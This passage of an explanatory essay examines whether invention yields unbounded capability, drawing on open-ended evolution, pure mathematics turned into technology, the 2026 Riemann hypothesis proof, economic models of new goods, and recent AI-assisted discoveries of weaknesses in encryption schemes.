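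Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the system solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on one benchmark and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on another. It did worse without the archive, much as Avida's populations failed without stepping stones. The gains in capability were real, but the language model that wrote the changes stayed the same, and a score on a fixed set of tasks cannot exceed 100 percent.

In Digital Red Queen, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2026, a language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. The target keeps changing because each new program has to beat all the earlier ones. Over many rounds, the programs got better at fighting human-written opponents they had never faced. But programs from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, which suggests that they were converging on a similar general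 strategy.

None of these artificial systems has shown unbounded novelty, and no finite run could prove that a system had it. In the two clearest cases of evolution producing a new ability, EQU and growth on citrate, researchers had provided the opportunity in advance. If the opportunities are fixed, evolution can use them up, and further change then brings only variety or better performance.

Hughes and colleagues cite four conditions for open-ended evolution that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2014. One is that new organisms must create new opportunities for others to survive. Tierra met this condition briefly, when self-copying programs made parasites possible. Technology meets it more often. The car created a use for traffic lights and filling stations, and the computer created one for sorting algorithms. Nobody has shown that such a chain must continue forever, or that every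 link in it adds an important capability.

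## How pure mathematics has become technology

Defenders of pure mathematics often point to theories that unexpectedly became useful long after they were developed. They usually contrast these cases with the view of the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), "I have never done anything 'useful'". Hardy added that nobody had found a use in war for number theory or relativity, or seemed likely to for many years. Armies now depend on number theory for encryption and on relativity for satellite navigation.

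Four cases come up especially often:

| Mathematics | Technology usually credited to it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leonhard Euler's theorem on remainders, 1763 | Public-key encryption, 1973 | 210 years |
| George Boole's algebra of logic, 1847 | Systematic design of switching circuits, 1930s | About 90 years |
| Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, 1854 | Satellite navigation (GPS), 1977 | 123 years |
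| Johann Radon's theorem on line totals, 1917 | CT scanners, 1971 | 54 years |

### Number theory and encryption

Until the 1970s, two people exchanging secret messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the recipient can unlock it. They had no general system for doing this. HLFF's *The Internet Chronicles* describes how Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman then spent about a year looking for a calculation that was easy to do and hard to reverse. Rivest and Shamir proposed candidates, and Adleman, the mathematician of the three, kept breaking them.

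The system they found in 1977, RSA, uses Euler's theorem. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4<sup>3</sup>, which is 64, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The secret exponent is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). To work out the secret exponent, someone who knows only the published numbers must first find the two primes, which is very hard if they have hundreds of digits.

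This let strangers exchange secrets over an open line, which was new. The mathematics had existed for two centuries, but nobody had asked for a public key, and nobody could have done the arithmetic without computers. Once someone did ask, researchers quickly found a system that provided one. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same system in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until 1997.

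Engineers could perhaps have found the pattern in Euler's theorem by experimenting with remainders, because its proof takes less than a page. They would have had more trouble with elliptic-curve encryption, which Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed independently in 1985. It relies on a much deeper theory that mathematicians had developed for other reasons.

### Boolean algebra and switching circuits

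Boole wanted to express the laws of reasoning as algebra. In 1937 Claude Shannon, then a master's student at MIT, showed that the same algebra describes electrical switches. Two switches in a row carry current only if both are closed, which corresponds to "and". Two switches side by side carry current if either is closed, which corresponds to "or". A circuit for "(*x* and *y*) or (*x* and *z*)" has four switches, but the algebra simplifies this to "*x* and (*y* or *z*)", which needs only three.

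Telephone engineers had been building large switching circuits for decades, mostly by trial and experience, so at first Boolean algebra improved a task they could already do. Engineers could also arrive at the algebra without reading Boole. Akira Nakashima, an engineer at the Japanese company NEC, worked out similar rules from relay circuits in the mid-1930s and only later noticed that they were Boolean algebra.

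### The Radon transform and medical scanners

An X-ray beam measures the total amount of material along a line through the body. Radon proved that the totals along all possible lines determine how much material is at every point. In a simple example, a square of four cells has *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. If the top row adds up to 3, the left column to 4, the diagonal from *a* to *d* to 5 and the whole square to 10, then the first three totals add up to 12. That sum counts *a* three times and the other cells once, so 2*a* is 12 − 10, and *a* is 1. The other cells follow by subtraction.

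Doctors first scanned a patient's brain this way in 1971, and seeing soft tissue in cross-section without surgery was a new capability. But the inventors did not get the idea from Radon. The physicist Allan Cormack solved the problem independently in the 1950s and 1960s and learned of Radon's paper years later. Godfrey Hounsfield, the engineer who built the first clinical scanner, used a computer to adjust a picture of 6,400 cells until it agreed with 28,800 measurements. The scanner could not be built until computers and sensitive detectors were available, and it would probably have arrived at about the same time even if Radon had never written his paper.

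### Curved space and satellite navigation

A GPS receiver finds its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from satellites that carry atomic clocks. Gravity is weaker in orbit, which makes the clocks gain about 45.7 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground, while their speed makes them lose about 7.2. The net gain is 38.5 microseconds, in which light travels 11.5 kilometers. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which is written in Riemann's geometry, predicts this gain.

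The clock corrections that GPS needs hardly depend on Riemann's geometry of curved space, because Einstein derived the effects behind them without it. He derived the effect of speed on clocks in 1905 and the effect of gravity in 1907. He began to use Riemann's geometry only in 1912, after his friend Marcel Grossmann told him about it.

Engineers could also have discovered the drift by measuring it, then slowed the clocks to match without knowing about relativity. In 1977 the US Navy launched a test satellite and left the correction switched off for about 20 days. The clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, close to the 446.5 that relativity predicted. Satellite navigation already existed, as the Navy's Transit system had guided ships since the 1960s. Relativity explained the drift in advance and made a better system easier to build.

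Of the four cases, only encryption clearly fits the story in which pure mathematics goes unused for centuries and then makes something new possible. Engineers or physicists reinvented the mathematics in two of the other cases, and could have done without it in the third.

### How much mathematics finds a use

Four successes are weak evidence about mathematics as a whole without a count of the failures. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. A paper cited by a patent is one step from technology, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80 percent connected to a later patent, usually in two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents.

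A paper can count toward the 80 percent figure even if no invention uses its results. A patent on a camera might cite a paper on image compression, which cites a survey, which cites a theorem that the camera does not use. With millions of papers and several steps allowed, there are many such chains. The figure also leaves out papers that nobody cited.

The data could also miss uses of mathematics for other reasons. Most countries do not grant patents on mathematical formulas as such, and engineers rarely cite a theorem they learned from a textbook. Kevin Bryan, Yasin Ozcan and Bhaven Sampat showed in 2020 that the text of patents mentions many papers missing from the front-page reference lists that most citation studies use. The distances give a rough ranking of fields but cannot show what share of pure mathematics has ever been useful.

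The famous cases cannot show how often mathematics leads to technology, because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. The database zbMATH lists more than four million mathematical publications. If one in ten had led to a technology, there would be 400,000 success stories, and if only one in 10,000 had, there would be 400. Both numbers are far larger than the number of examples in any popular book, so the same dozen favorites would appear at either rate.

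Some claimed applications of pure mathematics are not real. Amit (2021), in *The Overselling of Mathematics*, blames popularizers for these claims, saying they want to connect a subject they love with everyday life. When the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck died in 2014, a New York Times obituary credited his work with applications in genetics, cryptography and robotics. Amit calls this "just plain false".

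There is also a bias in the other direction, because mathematics from the 1990s has had only about 30 years to be applied, whereas Euler's theorem went 210 years without a use. Some of the mathematics that looks useless now will be applied later. But a long period without a use is not evidence that one will come, because theories that are never applied also go that long without one.

### Wigner's "unreasonable effectiveness"

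The physicist Eugene Wigner gave a reason to expect more successes. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), he argued that mathematicians choose their concepts largely for their beauty, yet physicists find that these concepts describe nature far more accurately than anyone had reason to expect. He called this fit a miracle. For example, Newton could check the law of gravitation only to about 4 percent, but it proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent.

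The mathematician Richard Hamming replied in 1980 that part of the miracle comes from how people look. He retold Arthur Eddington's story of fishermen who examined their catch and concluded that the sea held no fish below a certain size, when smaller fish had slipped through their net. Physicists likewise concentrate on problems that mathematics can handle, and they pick or invent mathematics to suit them. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness added in 2008 that mathematics unsurprisingly suits physical problems, since much of it grew out of them. Riemann, for instance, ended his 1854 lecture on curved spaces by asking what the geometry of physical space might be.

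These replies explain why some of the mathematics fits nature, but they explain less well why Newton's law was so much more accurate than the data behind it. The puzzle matters less for technology. Encryption does not depend on a mysterious fit with nature, because its designers chose the mathematics first and built the system around it. Wigner's claim also concerns the laws of physics, which may be few. Even if mathematics describes them miraculously well, that does not mean people will keep finding new uses for new mathematics.

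### The Riemann hypothesis

A recent proof lets us examine a famous mathematical truth without first waiting to see whether it proves useful. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines five days after the announcement.

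The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … and is extended to complex numbers. It states that wherever the function equals zero and the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1, that real part is exactly ½. The locations of these zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. A smooth formula called Li(*x*) estimates the number of primes below *x*, and John D. Cook (2026) explains in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis limits the error to about √*x* × log *x*. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes below 10<sup>24</sup>, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is within about one part in eight billion.

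Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Programmers had more reason to care about this version because some algorithms depended on it.

The best known is Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number *n* is prime. It halves *n* − 1 until the result is odd, raises a chosen number, called a base, to that power, and then squares the result repeatedly, keeping only remainders after division by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainders must follow a certain pattern. For 15, halving 14 gives 7, and 2<sup>7</sup> is 128, which leaves a remainder of 8. If 15 were prime, the remainder would be 1 or 14, so 15 is not prime.

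Some composite numbers pass the test for some bases. *Four primality testing algorithms* (2008) explains that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, a number that passes for every base up to 2(log *n*)<sup>2</sup> must be prime. For a prime of about 300 digits, the size used in RSA, that means about a million bases. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) says that Miller's method "might generate an incorrect answer" if the hypothesis is false, but users have known since November that it never does.

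Few of them needed to know, because Michael Rabin had turned Miller's method into a random test that does not depend on the hypothesis. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so the chance that it passes for 20 random ones is less than one in a trillion. *Four primality testing algorithms* notes that a few random tests are enough for most commercial purposes. People who want certainty have had other methods for years. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published one in 2002 that is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time, without assuming any unproven hypothesis. Another, based on elliptic curves, routinely proves that numbers with thousands of digits are prime.

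The new theorem improves the best guarantees. With fast multiplication, Miller's test takes about (log *n*)<sup>4</sup> steps, while the best versions of the 2002 method take about (log *n*)<sup>6</sup>. But Miller's program runs at the same speed and gives the same answers as it did before November.

Other algorithms are similar. A standard method for finding square roots modulo a prime first needs a number that is not a square modulo that prime. The generalized hypothesis implies that a small one exists, so a program can find it by checking candidates in order. But half of the nonzero remainders are not squares, so a program that guesses at random needs only two tries on average.

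Some number theory research software assumes versions of the Riemann hypothesis that apply to number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), which the company Axiom Math posted on November 29, proves one such version for two large classes of these systems, but not for all of them.

Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) sums up what the new proof means for cryptography as "nothing at all", although many people expected it to threaten internet security. Amit had called the idea of such a threat "sheer nonsense", because programs can already find large primes quickly, and doing so does not help anyone find the prime factors of a large number. Schneier (2018), in *New Findings About Prime Number Distribution Almost Certainly Irrelevant to Cryptography*, made the same point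 about an earlier discovery. To create an RSA key, a program tries random numbers until it finds a prime, so RSA does depend on how common primes are. But Key Material explains that programmers can already use the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, to work out how many tries to expect, which is about 355 for a 1,024-bit prime if they skip even numbers.

An attacker would have had no reason to wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had checked more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function, and nearly everyone believed the hypothesis. If its truth had made codes easier to break, attackers could have assumed it, run the program and checked whether it decrypted the messages. When people already believe a conjecture and can test it in use, they get most of its practical value before anyone proves it.

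The Riemann hypothesis was famous because it was difficult and a great deal of mathematics depended on it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, says that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", all of which are now settled. Yates expects no "magical new technology", but compares the proof to understanding the atom before nuclear power existed, and says that such insights have often proved useful in unexpected ways. This argument is subject to survivorship bias, because it draws only on insights that turned out to be useful. It also applies better to the proof's methods than to the theorem, because the methods are new, while people have been able to assume the theorem since 1859.

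## Whether capability levels off when goals are fixed

Invention can continue forever without making people much better at achieving any particular goal. If a goal has a best possible outcome and people already come close to it, new knowledge can add only the small improvement that remains. For example, the best error-correcting codes already come very close to Shannon's limit.

### What information is worth

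Suppose a coin has landed under a cup, and a bet pays $100 for calling it correctly and nothing otherwise. Someone who guesses wins half the time, for an average of $50. Someone who lifts the cup first always wins $100. The $50 difference is the most that any information could be worth to the bettor, even a complete theory of coin tossing and all the mathematics behind it. A witness who is right 80 percent of the time raises the average to $80, so the witness's report is worth $30.

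To calculate the value of information for any choice, decision theorists take the average result of choosing after learning it and subtract the average result of the best choice without it. If the best possible outcome is worth *M* and a person can already expect *V*, no amount of information can add more than *M* − *V*.

Useful discoveries could still continue forever. The first might close half the gap, the second half of what remains, and so on. In the coin bet, these discoveries would be worth $25, $12.50, $6.25 and ever smaller amounts, but their total would never exceed $50. However the $50 is divided, at most 5,000 discoveries could add a cent or more each.

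The $50 limit applies to a single bet. A way of seeing through cups could gain a gambler $50,000 over a thousand bets, and higher stakes would also make it worth more. So the argument works only if the stakes and the number of opportunities are fixed along with the goal.

### Tables of answers

A counting argument also supports saturation. If a task's input is eight bits long and its answer is yes or no, there are 256 possible inputs with two possible answers each, so there are 2<sup>256</sup> such tasks, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. A program for any of them can store the 256 correct answers in a table. Each task therefore has a shortest program, which is not much longer than 256 bits.

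Speed also has a limit. Even Blum's speedups eventually stop helping on any finite set of inputs, so on any given machine some program has the lowest possible worst-case time for these 256 inputs. Once people have that program, no discovery can reduce the worst-case time on that machine.

The same reasoning applies to any fixed limits on the length of inputs and outputs, but the tables soon become too large to build. For inputs of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary text, the table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. People could keep finding better methods for such a task for billions of years. The argument proves that a ceiling exists, but does not show whether anyone is close to it.

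In checkers, people have reached the limit of capability. The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta first worked backward from the end of the game to find the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the start until they reached those positions. In 2007, 18 years after the project began, they announced that either player can always force a draw. No discovery can therefore help a player beat a perfect opponent.

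More knowledge could still help a checkers player against an imperfect opponent. The Alberta strategy guarantees at least a draw, but it does not identify the positions people find most confusing, and a player who knew them could win more often. This benefit is also limited, since nobody can win more than 100 percent of their games.

### Goals without a maximum

These limits don't apply if there is no best possible outcome. But a goal without a maximum may not require any new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to write down ever larger numbers can keep adding one.

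The Busy Beaver problem gives a goal that does require new knowledge. Suppose a mathematician scores one point for each Busy Beaver number whose value they can prove. The possible score has no limit, and no single algorithm or consistent list of axioms is enough to keep scoring forever. If ZFC is consistent, a mathematician who used only ZFC could score at most 214 points.

Someone with this goal would keep needing new axioms, so for them endless mathematics would mean endless improvement. But a practical reason to want the points is hard to find.

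### Contests

In a contest, the best possible outcome can be fixed while a rival's progress keeps undoing earlier gains. Suppose two firms equally divide a market worth $100 a day. One discovers a better method and its share rises to $60, but the other soon matches it and both return to $50. Each discovery is briefly worth $10 a day to the firm that makes it. This can happen any number of times because each firm loses its gain before making another, and the firms' combined earnings stay at $100 a day throughout.

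In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht. If one has a yacht 200 meters long and the other builds one of 210 meters, the first has to build a longer one. Economic growth can make both yachts longer, but it can never satisfy both owners. Their shipbuilders may gain new capabilities from building ever longer yachts.

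Contests reward discovery only while there are better moves to find. If two billionaires competed to own the longer yacht, but their harbor had no room for one longer than 300 meters, both would eventually own a 300-meter yacht. Two perfect checkers players would draw every game. A contest can keep producing new capabilities only if its rules allow an unlimited range of moves or the players can change the rules.

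### New products

Knowledge can also create new things to want. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only product is horses. Each additional horse is worth less to its owner than the last, so welfare rises toward a ceiling. Trammell thinks a middle-class American today is better off than a middle-class member of that society could be with any number of horses. Better ways to breed horses would eventually make almost no difference, but a new product such as a smartphone could raise the ceiling.

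In Trammell's model, a consumer divides total consumption *C* equally among *N* products. The benefit from each product has the same upper limit, and the consumer's utility, or welfare, is the sum of the benefits. A number γ, greater than 1, measures how quickly the benefit of having more of one product diminishes. The ceiling on utility is then *N*/(γ − 1). If γ is 2 and *C* is at least as large as *N*, utility is *N* × (1 − *N*/*C*), which gives these results:

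| Products | Total consumption | Utility | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 16 | 20 |

With ten products, raising consumption from 100 to 1,000 increases utility only from 9 to 9.9. Adding ten new products while consumption stays at 100 increases utility from 9 to 16.

The model assumes that no quantity of the old products can make up for the lack of a new one. Many standard growth models assume the opposite. Trammell accepts that more of the old products can make up for the lack of some new products but not others. For example, a loaf of bread twice the usual size does not raise the ceiling, because people could already buy two loaves.

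*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy in which each product gradually becomes cheaper until it is free in unlimited quantities. People then spend their money on newer products that are still scarce. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are already free, but people still pay for new books. Each product adds at most one unit of utility, but total utility rises at a steady rate forever because new products keep arriving.

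Economic growth is a poor guide to whether this is happening, because growth can slow while technology is still making people better off. In another of Trammell's examples, the supply of food grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by only 1 percent a year. As people get more food than they want, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and growth in gross domestic product (GDP) falls toward 1 percent. Yet they have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

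Steady growth doesn't require ever faster invention either. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) shows that GDP can keep growing at a positive rate in the long run if the same number of new goods appears each year and their prices and quantities follow a typical product life cycle.

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) tried to measure welfare gains without relying on GDP. They used the higher wages people demand for dangerous jobs, which show how much people value the rest of their lives compared with money. They estimate that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. A conventional calculation, in which higher consumption brings people closer to a fixed ceiling on utility, shows it only about doubling. They suggest that one natural explanation for the difference is that new and better goods raised the ceiling.

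Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this result. The main estimate uses an interest rate one percentage point above the rate on US Treasury bills. If the correct rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even with the main assumptions, one version of the estimate in their presentation slides shows lifetime utility falling 0.5 percent a year between 1980 and 2024. The web and the smartphone arrived during those years, so either the new products did less for welfare than the theory suggests or the method leaves something out.

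Trammell says that welfare per person could in principle grow without limit, but this depends on new products being as valuable as old ones. If the first product could add at most one unit of utility, and this maximum halved with each new product, an infinite number of products would add no more than two units. The model also leaves out the time it takes to enjoy products, and someone who divided a day equally among a million of them would have less than a tenth of a second for each.

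In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) guesses that there is a ceiling on what today's goods can do for people, and that new goods have raised such ceilings many times before. In a comment on the article, Jess Riedel argues that GDP could still grow rapidly after advanced AI arrives if some people have large enough ambitions, such as exploring the Andromeda galaxy, but that growth would slow if people devoted nearly all their efforts to goals that are "intrinsically upper bounded". Riedel expects physical limits such as the speed of light to end rapid growth eventually.

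### Running out of important discoveries

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where technology can do nearly everything people need done. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people in this world have already made all the worthwhile scientific discoveries, except perhaps some that would require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way.

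Bostrom suggests that humans might have a limited supply of profound truths they can understand, whereas simpler pleasures are renewable. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he writes that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be no less valuable than one they drank a century earlier. He compares life after progress has stopped to "a living kaleidoscope", which keeps making new patterns within fixed limits.

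Mathematics could continue forever even if capability levels off, but most new theorems might differ from the old ones without giving anyone a new ability.

A solved world would not satisfy every desire. Billionaires, for example, would still compete over yachts. Some people might also want improvement for its own sake. Goodreads' *Deep Utopia Quotes* includes Bostrom's example of wanting to have more tomorrow than today, a goal nobody can permanently achieve.

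People could also invent goals, as they do in games. Bostrom points out that golfers could put the ball in the hole by hand, but the rules require a club. In a solved world, people could likewise choose a goal and forbid themselves the technology that would make it easy. They could invent such goals endlessly, but pursuing them would develop skill within the rules rather than new technology.

Bostrom's prediction is about discoveries important enough to change what people can do or how they understand the world. Deutsch argues that every solution brings new problems, and he also counts goals that nobody has yet. If those new problems matter as much as today's, a civilization could solve every problem it has now and be no closer to running out of useful discoveries.

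### Physical limits on value

Even if knowledge keeps creating new goals, the laws of physics may limit how much anyone can achieve. Sandberg and Manheim argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that our decisions can create only a finite amount of value, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

One argument for limits concerns economic growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time. At 2 percent growth a year, an economy would be about 10<sup>86</sup> times larger after 10,000 years. By then, ships that left today could have reached only part of the Milky Way, and the whole observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Growth at that rate therefore cannot last, although slower growth could continue for much longer.

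Some things might be valuable without being part of the economy, so Sandberg and Manheim also argue for a much higher limit on value of every kind. A finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so the beings in it could tell apart only finitely many outcomes and assign them only finitely many values. This would also limit Trammell's new products, because nobody could distinguish more than a finite number of them.

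*Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) makes a more cautious version of this point, noting that if the part of the universe we can affect has only finitely many possibilities, perhaps no measurable quantity can grow without limit. A goal with no mathematical maximum, such as collecting Busy Beaver points, would then have one in practice.

These limits are so high that we can infer little from them about when progress might slow. A civilization could keep gaining important capabilities for billions of years and still be far below them.

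Current physics might also be wrong. A commenter on the EA Forum post *the upper limit of value* put the chance that we are mistaken about physics being finite at more than 0.1 percent. Any chance of infinite value, however small, makes the average over all possibilities infinite. But a civilization that acted on this average would have to put a small chance of infinite value ahead of even enormous finite benefits that it was almost certain to achieve.

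## Mathematical discoveries that break encryption

Code makers and code breakers can undo each other's advances with new discoveries, many of them in pure mathematics. Someone who learns a fast way to break a cipher may need only a computer and a copy of the encrypted messages to use it. Most other dangerous knowledge is useless without materials. For example, someone who learns how a nuclear weapon works still needs uranium to build one.

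Public-key encryption is especially exposed to mathematical discoveries, because the published key always contains enough information to work out the secret one. Messages are safe only because working it out takes too much computation, and nobody has proved that there is no faster method. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which people have studied for about 350 years, according to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). That history is good evidence that factoring is hard, but not proof. There could also be a way to break RSA without factoring.

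Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but every efficient program almost always fails to reverse it on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Such a proof would also show that P and NP are different. Proving that P and NP are different would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because NP problems might be hard only in rare cases.

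### Shor's algorithm and SIKE

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered that a quantum computer could factor large numbers in polynomial time. His method uses remainders that repeat in cycles. Dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8 and 1, which repeat in a cycle of length four. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a number with 600 digits, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could detect its length. A similar algorithm breaks elliptic-curve encryption.

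Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to do this to real keys, so Shor's discovery has not let anyone read a message in more than 30 years. It still matters because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a computer exists. Bellovin notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards, therefore held a competition for "post-quantum" systems that even a quantum computer should not be able to break. One candidate, SIKE, used maps between elliptic curves and grew out of a 2011 proposal. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an attack on SIKE. It completely broke the system in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

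The attack on SIKE relied on a theorem in pure mathematics that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem had been available for the whole life of the system, but nobody had seen the connection. This is about as close as a theorem has come to being a dangerous capability by itself, since the attack needed no new machine. The attack did little harm because SIKE was still only a candidate for standardization. Cryptographers later used the same theorem to speed up the signature scheme SQIsign.

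### HAWK and AES

In July 2026 Anthropic announced two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. Each cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

HAWK is a post-quantum system for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review and was in the third round of a NIST competition when Claude found and checked an attack on it in about 60 hours. The attack uses a symmetry that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cuts the work needed to recover a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>. At a billion operations a second, that would take about five minutes instead of about 585 years.

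Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and NIST holds these competitions partly to find such flaws early.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a secret key. Its AES-128 version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Claude made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, mainly by avoiding a step that required trying 256 possibilities.

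The seven-round attack is still useless in practice because it requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> pieces of data chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion pieces a second. Claude also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of a cipher called LEA. Attacking that many rounds previously took about 2<sup>86</sup> operations. The new attack runs on a desktop computer, though the full cipher is unaffected.

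Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

### A galactic attack on lattices

The main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on a different kind of hard problem. A computer can easily solve hundreds of linear equations with hundreds of unknowns, but if each equation contains a small random error, every known method of solving them becomes extremely slow. Mathematicians can also describe this as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The standards use structured lattices, which correspond to equations with a repeating pattern, because they make the keys much shorter.

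On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. It had shown the work two weeks earlier to several cryptographers, whose review group, CIRG, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the algorithm. For a fixed number of patterned blocks of size *n*, the running time is roughly *n*<sup>*c* log *n*</sup> for some constant *c*, which grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

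The standards use blocks of size 256. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the formula would give 256<sup>8</sup>, or 2<sup>64</sup>, which would be alarming. But CIRG estimated that the attack would actually take far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the standards. CIRG called the attack galactic because it is much slower than older attacks on any system in use. The new algorithm also gains its advantage as the blocks grow, whereas the standards get stronger by adding blocks rather than enlarging them.

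The result could still matter later because it shows that attackers can exploit the pattern. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether they can ever make it more efficient than existing ones. Other researchers had already used the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis to find slightly better attacks for ordinary computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Anthropic as saying it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

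However, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which have no such pattern. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice encryption. Mathematical discoveries can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for trusting an encryption system.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

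Two days later, on December 2, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

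In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

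Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, but said it poses no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected systems by December 7, when the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian last updated a summary of the evidence. Claims about those systems are inference or hearsay.

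The most detailed inference comes from *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of encryption, including most elliptic curves, but it did not list RSA or the larger curves P-384 and P-521. It suggested RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA did not mention any advance in quantum computing.

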